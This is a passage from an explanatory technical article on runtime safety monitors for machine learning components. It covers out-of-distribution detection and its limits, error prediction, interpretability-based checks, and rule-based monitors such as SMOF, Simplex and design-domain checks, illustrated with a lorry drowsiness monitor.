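The last collection contains 655 images that people had mistakenly put into one of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images are hard by design, so 65% is not typical. But the results also overstate performance in one respect, because choosing the best detector for a collection requires labelled examples from it. A driver monitor could face both easy and hard cases. A covered camera lens should be as easy to detect as the plants, while a new type of spectacle lens might be closer in difficulty to the fish.

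Detectors work much better when they are told which unfamiliar objects to expect. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written labels, and gave them names of possible unfamiliar objects alongside the 1,000 known ones. With names generated by a language model, the best system still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images. With the correct names, the same system accepted only 6%, so its features were adequate and the problem was the generated list.

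Collecting outliers for training has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A firm that trains its check on covered lenses and ski goggles can expect it to catch similar obstructions, but has little reason to trust it to catch an eye patch.

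### Why a low likelihood is not enough

A monitor can model p_train(x) directly and flag inputs with a low value, using one of the many deep generative models that assign a likelihood to each image. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. In its best-known example, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. The paper also showed that no choice of parameters would remove the problem for one type of model. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images instead of their content.

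Part of the difficulty comes from geometry. If an input has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every feature is zero, but almost all samples lie about 32 units from that point, because √1000 ≈ 32. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times that of a typical sample. A blank input could therefore have a far higher likelihood than any real one, although it would practically never occur.

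Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model of the training data can't by itself determine how likely an input x is to be an outlier. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p_out(x) / p_train(x), where p_out is the density of outliers and p_train is the density of training data. The model estimates only p_train. In their example, training data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. At x = 2, the outlier density is about 7.4 times the training density, and at x = −2 it is about 400 times smaller. A perfect model of the training data gives both points the same likelihood, so a likelihood threshold flags both or neither. A poorly fitted model centred far to the left of 0 would detect outliers better.

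Some researchers have responded by testing whether an input is typical rather than likely. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a network that converts familiar images into Gaussian noise. A statistical test then checks whether the network's output for a new image could plausibly have come from the same distribution. In the 1,000-feature example, such a test would reject the blank input, because real noise is never all zeros. Li and colleagues reply that typicality can be defined in several ways, that these can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

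### What can be learned without examples of outliers

Better engineering might overcome some of these failures, but mathematical results limit how much it can achieve. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if, as a learner receives more familiar examples but no outliers, its error approaches the best achievable error for every pairing of familiar and outlier distributions under consideration. They proved that this is impossible for any non-trivial set of detectors if every pairing is allowed.

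A monitor cannot always tell that an input is unlike its training data, mainly because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. For example, a grainy night image could come from either a healthy camera or a failing one. No detector can avoid both kinds of error on such images, because flagging them all raises false alarms and accepting them all misses failures. Accepting them is better if failures are rare, and flagging them is better if failures are common, but the training data doesn't show how common failures are.

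Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. A finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and a gap might contain either familiar drivers who have not been recorded yet or outliers. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets this condition, but it can produce so many different images that meeting it helps little in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they also apply to ranking inputs without choosing a threshold.

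Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the unknown distribution. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar inputs and outliers did not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 work. They also found conditions under which it is learnable, for instance when every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from the region of familiar inputs. In that case, their procedure amounts to a nearest-neighbour check that accepts an input if it lies within τ of any training example. The check never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the number of training examples grows.

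However, a firm has to know τ, which it cannot establish from training data alone. Somebody has to decide which outliers matter and how different they are from normal driving. Fang and colleagues similarly recommend designing different algorithms for different situations. For the lorry, that would mean listing likely problems, such as a blocked lens or opaque glasses, and measuring how well the monitor detects each one.

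### The case against today's detectors

Li and colleagues argue that most current detectors measure the wrong thing, because they don't test whether an input came from a different distribution. Detectors that use a classifier's features measure whether those features are unusual, and detectors that use its confidence measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose.

A classifier's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether an input is familiar. It may assign a low-confidence label to a familiar photograph that contains several objects and a high-confidence label to an unfamiliar one. Across 14 image classifiers, methods based on confidence missed more than 60% of outliers on average when set to flag 5% of familiar images. Measuring disagreement among several models does not solve this, because with enough training data the models come to agree even though unfamiliar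 inputs still exist.

To find the limits of feature-based methods, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from the largest network they tested, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult collection. They also restricted the Mahalanobis method to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given collection of outliers. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

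They call the linear classifier's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might extract more information from the same features. But Balachandran's results support their main point. In 19 settings without contaminated training data, a classifier trained with labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained without them matched it. Balachandran describes the two sets of findings as complementary, since a contaminated test can be repaired, unlike a lack of information about outliers.

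Despite this critique, a detector can still catch obvious outliers, as the plant photographs show, and Li and colleagues accept that training on larger and more varied data generally helps. The critique also applies less to a check that measures a known problem directly, such as how much infrared light reaches the camera through a driver's glasses. But it is a good reason to distrust a single detection rate if the report doesn't specify which outliers were used to measure it.

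### When the inputs stay the same but the danger changes

Even a perfect support check would miss one kind of change. The joint distribution of inputs and danger has two parts:

p(x, danger) = p(x) × P(danger | x).

A support check uses only the input x. It may therefore detect distributional shift, which the survey by Ferreira and colleagues defines as a change in the inputs while the way labels arise from them stays the same. It cannot detect the opposite case, in which P(danger | x) changes but p(x) stays the same.

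Suppose the label is "left the lane within ten minutes", and the haulage firm moves its drivers from wide motorways to narrow country roads. The camera points at the driver's face, so assume that the images do not change. Slow blinking used to be followed by a lane departure in 20% of cases, and now it is in 40%. The risk model still outputs 0.2, which is half the true risk.

Any support check flags an input x when its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Because x has the same distribution as before, so does s(x), and the check flags the same fraction of inputs on average. If it flagged 5% of images on the motorway, it flags 5% on the country roads. Accumulating p-values doesn't help, however long the monitor runs, because their distribution is also unchanged.

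The firm could detect the change by comparing the monitor's scores with outcomes. Among 50 independent cases with a score of 0.2, it should expect about 10 lane departures, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Twenty departures would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But someone has to record the outcomes, and the monitor's warnings may alter them.

The firm could also add an input that reflects the cause of the change. If the monitor received road width from a map, narrow roads would produce unfamiliar values, which the support check could flag. This works only for causes that somebody has thought to measure. If worn tyres caused the extra danger, the faces, the roads and the support check's scores would all look normal.

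## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the model is wrong?

On the country roads, the risk model was wrong about images that looked completely familiar. A model can also be right about an unfamiliar image. For example, it may correctly score a driver wearing an orange woolly hat that appears nowhere in the training data, because his eyes are in full view. A support check tests only whether an input is unusual, not whether the model fails on it.

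Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, introduced a name for the second property. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which its output is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The scope belongs to one particular model. If a firm trains a new network on the same data, the region covered by the data stays the same, but the new network will get different images wrong.

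Familiarity and correctness can combine in four ways:

| Input | Output | Image classifier | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | A drowsy driver, blinking slowly, who scores 0.85 |
| Familiar | Wrong | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" | An alert driver with narrow eyes who scores 0.85 |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A cat brightened by a factor of four, still labelled "cat" | An alert driver in an orange hat who scores 0.05 |
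| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A frog shown to a network that knows only cats and dogs | A drowsy driver in wraparound sunglasses who scores 0.2 |

A perfect support check would accept the model's incorrect label "ship" for the frog and reject its correct label for the brightened cat.

Someone has to decide when a risk score counts as wrong. A calibrated score of 0.2 is not wrong just because one driver who received it was drowsy. The firm could define failure as giving no alert when a driver is drowsy, or as giving a score that differs by more than 0.1 from the true frequency of drowsiness among similar drivers. The model's scope depends on which definition the firm chooses.

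The edge of the familiar region is even harder to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These accuracies don't show where the photographs became OOD, whereas a prediction can be marked right or wrong wherever the true label is known.

### A perfect detector that misses errors

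Guérin and colleagues then measured how well OOD detection can substitute for error detection. They used networks trained on three collections of small images and paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed things the network had no label for, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of familiar images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. With two network designs, this made 54 test settings.

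A good OOD score can give a false impression of safety. The researchers had assembled the test sets themselves, so they knew which images were unfamiliar and could simulate a detector that always told them apart from familiar ones. This detector would get a perfect score on an ordinary OOD test. Yet in at least half of the 18 settings with new classes, it caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest were on familiar images. It did worse on the altered images and the attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

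A test with many unfamiliar images can overstate the share of errors that an OOD detector catches in daily use. Suppose a network is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 1,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,070 errors, or 93%. If only 10 of every 1,000 images in daily use are unfamiliar, the network makes about 69 errors on familiar images and 10 on unfamiliar ones, so the same detector catches about 13% of them.

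Choosing a monitor by its results on OOD tests can also lead to the wrong choice. Among six real monitors, one that draws boxes around the features of the training images caught the largest share of errors, but it did not have this lead at spotting unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues then left out training images that the network had misclassified, because these stretched the boxes. This raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in precision.

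When a detector flags a familiar photograph because the classifier is unsure of its label, Li and colleagues count the flag as a failure, but Guérin and colleagues count it as a success if the classifier's label is wrong. A confidence score can therefore be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs but useful for detecting errors.

The two aims can also conflict during training. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outliers. This helped it detect most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered images of known objects fell by more than 10%. A drowsiness model trained this way might give a low-confidence score to the driver in the orange hat, whom it used to score correctly.

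Dario, Guérin and colleagues propose classifying monitors by the data they use. An OOD monitor would use only the input and other sensor data, while any monitor that uses the model's internal features or output would be an OMS monitor. Their reason is that an unusual feature may come from an unusual image or from the network's misreading of an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases. On this view, Mahalanobis distance computed on a network's features is an OMS monitor, and engineers should judge it by the errors it catches.

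### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, but a monitor in use must have a threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how to choose it when nobody knows what will go wrong. They built 24 monitors on the same three image collections and tested each against nine threats, again made up of new classes, altered images and attacks. For every test they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

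- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the threat used in the test;
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats;
- familiar images and examples of all nine.

Tuning on familiar images alone is possible because the networks mislabel between 7% and 27% of them, which provides errors to catch.

The measure that the tuning tries to maximise matters too. Dang and colleagues began with the F1 score, and in 116 of 864 runs it led to a threshold that rejected everything. This happens when errors dominate the tuning set. If 90% of the outputs are wrong, rejecting all of them gives an F1 score of about 0.95. The researchers therefore tried balancing the classes before computing F1, and also tried the g-mean:

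g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero. The g-mean generally produced less cautious monitors than the balanced F1 score did, and these monitors rejected fewer correct outputs.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included the threat that the monitor would face. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse, and with those eight in the set, including the relevant threat made no difference. When the threat was unknown, the best choice was to tune on familiar images alone and maximise the g-mean. This also balanced the two kinds of error better than the common practice of accepting 95% of correct outputs.

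Dang and colleagues use one case to explain why mixed examples do harm. A varied set of threats includes heavily altered images that the network still labels correctly and barely altered ones that it gets wrong. The scores for right and wrong outputs then spread out and overlap, so the threshold is poorly set for any single threat. A haulage firm that expects mirrored glasses should therefore film drivers wearing them. Assorted strange images are no substitute for this footage, though the researchers think that examples closely related to the expected threat might still help.

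### Training a monitor to predict failure

Engineers can also make a model fail on purpose and train a second model to recognise the conditions. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads German speed-limit signs and gets 98% of clear images right. They added haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C,

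x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε sets the strength, and they added blur by averaging neighbouring pixels. Five levels of each gave 25 versions of the same 4,110 images.

They then measured the network's accuracy on each version and used it to assign a driving mode. The car could drive normally on the 15 versions where accuracy was at least 70%. It would limit its speed on the seven where accuracy was between 40% and 70%, and stop or hand over to a person on the three where accuracy was below 40%. A second network learned to predict the mode from a single image and was right on 92% of held-out images.

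Always predicting "drive normally" would have been right about 60% of the time. The held-out images also had the same kinds and levels of damage as the training images, and probably included copies of the same signs, because the researchers split the images at random after damaging them. The labels are a deeper limitation, because each one describes a whole version instead of one image. If the network reads 75% of the signs in a version correctly, the 25% it misreads are still labelled "drive normally". The monitor has therefore learned how much haze and blur usually reduce this network's accuracy, but not which signs the network misreads. It is still more useful than a check that rejects any image with a trace of haze.

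*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) labels each image separately. Its monitor checks YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images, and an image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses even one person in it. The monitor also runs DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. It reduces each model's features to a list of 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training on about 58,000 labelled photographs makes the lists point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones.

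The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of safe images, then counted how many of the people in the accepted images had been found by YOLOv8.

| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar images (average of six collections) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, nearest-neighbour distance predicted missed people barely better than chance (AUROC 0.54). Two other OOD methods did no better, which supports Guérin's point that such methods fail to detect errors on familiar inputs. The comparison with the new monitor is uneven because only that monitor learned from labelled failures. A simpler monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%. One that used both models' features and replaced the angle with an ordinary trained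 output reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining labelled failures with both sets of features, and very little from the angle.

The unfamiliar images were cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. On these images, the advantage over nearest-neighbour distance shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 1.4, and nearest-neighbour distance performed better on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and novel images, but its own results contradict this.

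Zimmermann and colleagues had expected novel images to trigger an alarm by default, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular. But YOLOv8 missed about two-thirds of the people in the unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted. The monitor was better at ranking unfamiliar images than at deciding which to accept. Its average AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.80, against 0.69 for nearest-neighbour distance. The threshold is probably part of the problem, because the researchers had tuned it on familiar photographs.

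### Checking for the features an output relies on

A monitor could instead look inside the model for the evidence needed for a correct output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) do this for a network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, developers should monitor a model's input, output and internal picture of the situation. The researchers consider the last of these the least developed.

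The network divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. For each runway corner, a final layer gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the patch positions. This layer has only about 1,500 adjustable numbers, too few to hold much knowledge of runways, so that knowledge must be in the patch descriptions.

To break those descriptions into parts, the researchers used a method called K-SVD. It finds a dictionary of 512 directions, or atoms, such that a sum of at most eight of them closely approximates each description z:

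z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x's not zero.

The approximation captured over 90% of the variation in held-out descriptions. An atom might respond to painted runway markings or to the colours of one supplier's satellite pictures.

The researchers wanted to separate atoms that carry the content of the task from those that reflect visual style. Their images come from a flight simulator and three mapping services, which render the same kind of scene differently. For each atom, they measured the share of patches on which it was active in each of the four sources, then divided the standard deviation of these shares by their mean. An atom active on 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches scores about 0.07, and one active on 40% of patches from one source and none from the others scores 1.73. They called the half with the lowest scores "contentful" and the rest "stylistic".

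They then estimated how much the final layer relies on each atom by multiplying the strength of the atom's connection to that layer by its average activity. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of accuracy, because a second network trained from scratch had a share of 80% even though its mean error on test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. The measure may also be biased towards contentful atoms, because an atom that is active in all four sources can easily have a high average activity.

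The monitor works as follows:

1. Average the patch descriptions, using the weights that the final layer gives them.
2. Find the eight or fewer atoms that best approximate the average.
3. Start from a score that favours rejection, and add a fixed positive amount for each atom present from a selected list.
4. Reject the output if the total is too low.

The researchers selected the list by training on images with and without a runway, using a penalty to remove atoms of little use. In one typical setting, this kept 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of them were contentful, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The monitor then distinguished images with a runway from those without one with an AUROC of 0.96.

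Valentin and colleagues also use the term "out-of-model-scope", but they apply it to any input that lacks these features, whether or not the network's output is wrong. The two meanings would coincide only if the network failed on every input that lacks the features and succeeded on every input that has them.

The test does not establish either. The images without a runway are crops in which all four runway corners lie outside the frame, so no network could have located them. Much smaller errors are dangerous in landing. According to the paper, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres, and the median error of the better network is 1.9 pixels. An image of a hazy runway could activate every atom on the list and still produce an error of five pixels. A direct test would use only images that contain a runway and compare the pixel errors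 on those the monitor accepts with the errors on those it rejects.

Evidence is also needed that missing atoms cause the network to fail. If the network can find a corner from the runway's edges when the painted markings are worn away, a monitor that flags the missing markings would raise a false alarm. Engineers could test this by deleting one atom at a time from the descriptions and measuring how much the error grows, which Valentin and colleagues leave to future work. They chose the 34 atoms because they help reveal a runway, but the network's output may not depend on all of them. They also warn that all four image sources could share a quirk, such as clear skies, which their method would then wrongly treat as content.

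Finally, a monitor of internal features can only use what those features represent. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on images with unexpected marks. With a network that classifies skin lesions, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the detectors did worse when a mark's colour differed from what the network had learned to look at. By recolouring the marks, the researchers ruled out other differences between the images as the cause. They also report that marks with these differing colours reduce the network's accuracy, so detectors can miss marks that cause errors.

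A drowsiness monitor built on Valentin's method would check for features that track eyelids and pupils. It should reject images of the driver in wraparound sunglasses, whose eyes aren't visible. It would accept images of the alert driver with narrow eyes because the eyelid features are present, even though the model wrongly classifies that driver as drowsy.

### The case for plain support checks

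A support check needs no examples of failure, which can be hard to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single robot, trained to put a square on a peg, that failed in several ways: it dropped the square early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on dropped squares may not recognise a tilted one. Gathering failures can also take many trials, and an earlier project had to record about 2,000 robot runs to get its examples. Xu and colleagues trained their monitor only on successful runs and used conformal calibration to limit false alarms. A haulage firm has even more reason to want such a monitor, because it cannot deliberately create examples of drivers falling asleep on the motorway.

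Unfamiliarity can also be good evidence of failure when a model generalises poorly. One of Xu's robots had learned to fold a flat towel, but it usually failed when given a crumpled one with a spatula beside it.

A check that reads only the input also saves time because, as Dario and colleagues point out, it can reject an input before the model runs. Their example is a range check on four properties of an image, including brightness and the amount of edges. Such a check does not depend on the model's internal features, so it works the same way when the firm replaces its network.

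Failure predictors, by contrast, are learned models. A monitor trained on haze and blur has no data on snow, and Zimmermann's results show that a predictor can lose much of its advantage on new kinds of image. A failure predictor therefore needs its own check that inputs resemble its training data. It is also reasonable to reject some unfamiliar inputs that the monitored model would have got right, because nobody could have known that in advance.

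A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm for every novelty, including those that the model handles well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that reduces these alarms without using failure data. It raises an alarm only if recent camera images are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also uncertain. To measure uncertainty, it samples many possible actions and calculates how widely they scatter. It does not count two clear alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, as uncertainty. In five simulated and real settings, this monitor predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the other methods tested.

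If an alarm required both an unfamiliar input and low model confidence, the driver in the orange hat would not trigger a false alarm, provided that the model is confident about him. But there would also be no alarm when the model is confidently wrong about something new, as it may be about a drowsy driver in dark glasses.

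## What can a fixed rule guarantee?

A drowsiness model's score depends on the examples it learned from, so the model can be confidently wrong about a driver in dark glasses. The lorry's buzzer rule instead compares two measured values with two fixed limits, so anyone can work out its result for any pair of values before the lorry leaves the depot.

Safety monitors use three kinds of rules: limits, ODD checks and interlocks. A limit compares a measured quantity with a threshold. In an example from *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014), a robot must apply its emergency brake above 2 m/s because harm becomes inevitable at 3 m/s. The gaze times that regulators set for driver monitors are also limits. An ODD check tests whether the system is inside its stated conditions, such as the range of positions and angles for which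 engineers designed a runway detector. Leaving that range may not be dangerous in itself, but there is no guarantee that the detector works outside it. An interlock forbids an action while some condition holds. For example, a wheeled robot may not extend its arm while driving fast.

### What verification covers

A tester can check the buzzer rule in nine tests, using values just below, at and just above its limits of 20 km/h and three seconds. A reviewer can also match every line of code to a line of the written requirement. Nobody can match a drowsiness network to its requirements this way, because its internal numbers don't correspond to separate requirements. Dario and colleagues point out that most ODD monitors are rule-based and that engineers can therefore verify and certify them.

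A safety proof for a rule that controls motion has to include some physics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that cars obeying a formal rule for following distance do not collide. The proof covers the cars' decisions and their continuous movement along the lane, and it also holds for the code generated from the model.

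Verifying the buzzer's code shows that the code follows the rule for every value it could receive, but not that those values are accurate, that three seconds is the right limit, or that a buzzer wakes a sleeping driver.

### A stopping-distance guarantee

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its brakes take effect after a delay t and then slow it at a constant rate a. During the delay, the car covers a distance of vt. Braking to a stop then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The car stops in time if the monitor commands full braking when the gap falls to

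d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance d is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. If the rule triggers braking at that distance, the car will not hit the obstacle, whatever the rest of its software outputs.

If the distance sensor reads 10% too far, it shows 43.3 metres when the true gap is 39.4 metres. The car then needs 3.9 metres more than it has in order to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). The proof is valid and the code has no mistakes, but the proof relies on a false premise about the sensor.

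Engineers can allow for an error if they know its maximum. If the sensor overestimates distance by at most 10%, braking at a reading of 47.7 metres restores the guarantee, but the car then brakes 4.3 metres early whenever the sensor is accurate. When a learned model estimates the distance from a camera image, engineers can measure its usual error on a test set, but this does not establish a maximum error for images unlike the training data.

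The sensor is only one of four things that the guarantee takes for granted.

A fixed rule's guarantee depends on correct measurements. Machin and colleagues explicitly assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect, and rely on redundancy and verification to make that true in practice. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes a security robot that drove into a toddler at a shopping centre in 2016. The child had fallen to the ground and the robot did not detect him, so a rule such as "stop within a metre of a person" would not have helped.

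With a fixed rule, the designer knows the limit on the worst case. That limit depends on how well the car brakes. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop instead of 43.3. The obstacle must also come into view early enough. If another car cuts in 30 metres ahead and stops instantly, the rule fires at once, but the car cannot stop in time.

**The guarantee assumes that the list of hazards is complete.** The braking rule covers only obstacles ahead. In 2017 another security robot of the same model fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain, and a check for obstacles would not have prevented the fall.

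**The fallback is safe.** Full braking protects the car from the obstacle, but a lorry close behind may run into it.

### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

Machin and colleagues developed a systematic way to get from a list of hazards to a set of rules. It became the Safety Monitoring Framework, described in *SMOF*. Their running example is a mobile robot with an arm:

1. A hazard analysis produces a condition that must always hold. Here, the arm must not extend beyond the base when the robot's speed v reaches a limit V₀.
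2. Engineers express the condition in values that the monitor can measure: either v < V₀ or the arm is folded.
3. They set aside a margin m below V₀. Speed now has three ranges (below V₀ − m, from there to V₀, and V₀ or above) and the arm has two positions, which gives six states. Driving at V₀ or above with the arm extended is the catastrophic state, and three other states can lead to it in one step.
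4. They list the available interventions, which are braking and locking the arm.
5. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of states, searches for rules that make the catastrophic state unreachable but keep the other states reachable.

One solution brakes the robot if its arm is extended and its speed is in the margin just below V₀, and locks the arm if it is folded and the speed is in the margin or above. The robot can still drive fast with its arm folded or work slowly with it extended. It only loses the ability to stay in the margin with its arm extended.

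The model makes no assumption about the robot's main software, which may attempt anything physically possible. Some modelling mistakes are harmless. If engineers forget that two variables depend on each other, the model includes movements that the real robot cannot make, but rules that are safe for all the modelled movements are also safe for the real ones. However, the model assumes that the interventions always work, so the engineers have to make sure that the brakes can hold the robot on the steepest slope it will meet.

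The last step of the search matters because a robot could avoid running into anyone by keeping its brakes on permanently. Masson reports that the search sometimes finds no satisfactory set of rules, often because the only safe ones would make the robot useless. The arm example has this problem if braking is the only intervention, because the folded arm could extend at any moment and the robot would always have to stay below V₀. Adding the arm lock solves the problem. Masson's thesis therefore adds tools that diagnose why the search failed and suggest new interventions.

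Engineers have applied SMOF to robots for manufacturing, feeding livestock and airport maintenance, according to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where the method originated. The airport robot measures runway lights at night, out of its operator's sight. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* lists five conditions from the robot's hazard analysis: it must not hit an obstacle, fall, enter a prohibited zone, exceed a certain speed, or travel far after losing contact with the operator. A model checker can prove that rules enforce these five conditions in the model, but it cannot detect a condition that the hazard analysis missed.

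### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture extends the braking rule to a whole control system. Engineers originally developed it to upgrade control software on running systems. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a verified simple controller, and a switch between them. The complex controller stays in charge as long as the simple one could still recover from any action the complex one takes next.

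Suppose the switch checks the car ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before the next check, a car travelling at 20 m/s could reach 20.3 m/s and cover 2.0 metres. It would then need another 44.5 metres to stop, so the switch must hand over at a gap of 46.5 metres rather than 43.3. With that allowance, the car will stop in time if the four premises hold, even if the complex controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

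*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an aviation standard with the same structure, ASTM F3269-21. When the output of a complex function crosses a preset threshold, a monitor switches to a recovery function. The designer chooses the threshold and must also decide whether to allow a return to the complex function. Control may flip back and forth between the two functions if the return is too easy, but without any return, one brief crossing disables the complex function for the rest of the flight.

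Simplex works only if a simple controller can do the emergency task. A simple controller can brake in a straight line, but Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for many tasks that involve interpreting images. If a lorry driver falls asleep on a bend, the fallback has to steer as well as brake, and it may need a learned model to find the lane. The haulage firm would then be relying on a second unverified component to handle failures of the first.

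### Keeping a learned component inside its design domain

An ODD check can limit when a learned component operates, even if no simple controller can replace it. Torens and colleagues tested this with a neural network that looks for people on the landing site of an air taxi. They flew a drone over mannequins at a German airfield. Rules checked four conditions:

- height between 20 and 50 metres;
- speed of at most 10 m/s;
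- camera tilt of at most 10 degrees;
- position inside a set of mapped boundaries.

The researchers chose the limits from their training data and engineering judgment. They then deliberately flew outside these limits, at 10 and 80 metres, at 15 m/s, and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Twelve flights produced 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled 587 of them, chosen at random.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
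|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the design domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Recall here is the share of mannequins that the network found. The improvement is large, but it depends on the share of flights outside the limits, which the researchers chose. An air taxi that rarely leaves its design domain would gain less. Inside the limits, the network still missed about one mannequin in eight. The rules can guarantee that an image comes from the right height and angle, but not that the network finds everyone in it.

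On the last flight, the researchers covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so height, speed and tilt were within their limits. But a separate measure of how many edges each image contained revealed the blur. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it.

Dario and colleagues report less encouraging results. Their runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. An ODD check of the aircraft's position and angle rejected 20.5% of the images (4.6% on which the detector was wrong and 15.9% on which it was right). The detector was therefore wrong on about 22% of the rejected images, so the check was little better at finding errors than random rejection. It still served its separate purpose of keeping the detector within the conditions its designers had specified.

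The air taxi also shows why the fallback needs its own analysis. If the network wrongly reports a person, the aircraft can wait or fly to another site, so one false alarm is not immediately dangerous. But false alarms at several sites could leave the aircraft with nowhere to land, and Torens and colleagues note that an attacker might cause these alarms deliberately. In their tests, the monitor only informed a human operator and had no connection to the autopilot.

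### The dispute over Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to put provable rules around a learned driver. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that road testing cannot establish safety. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by testing would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

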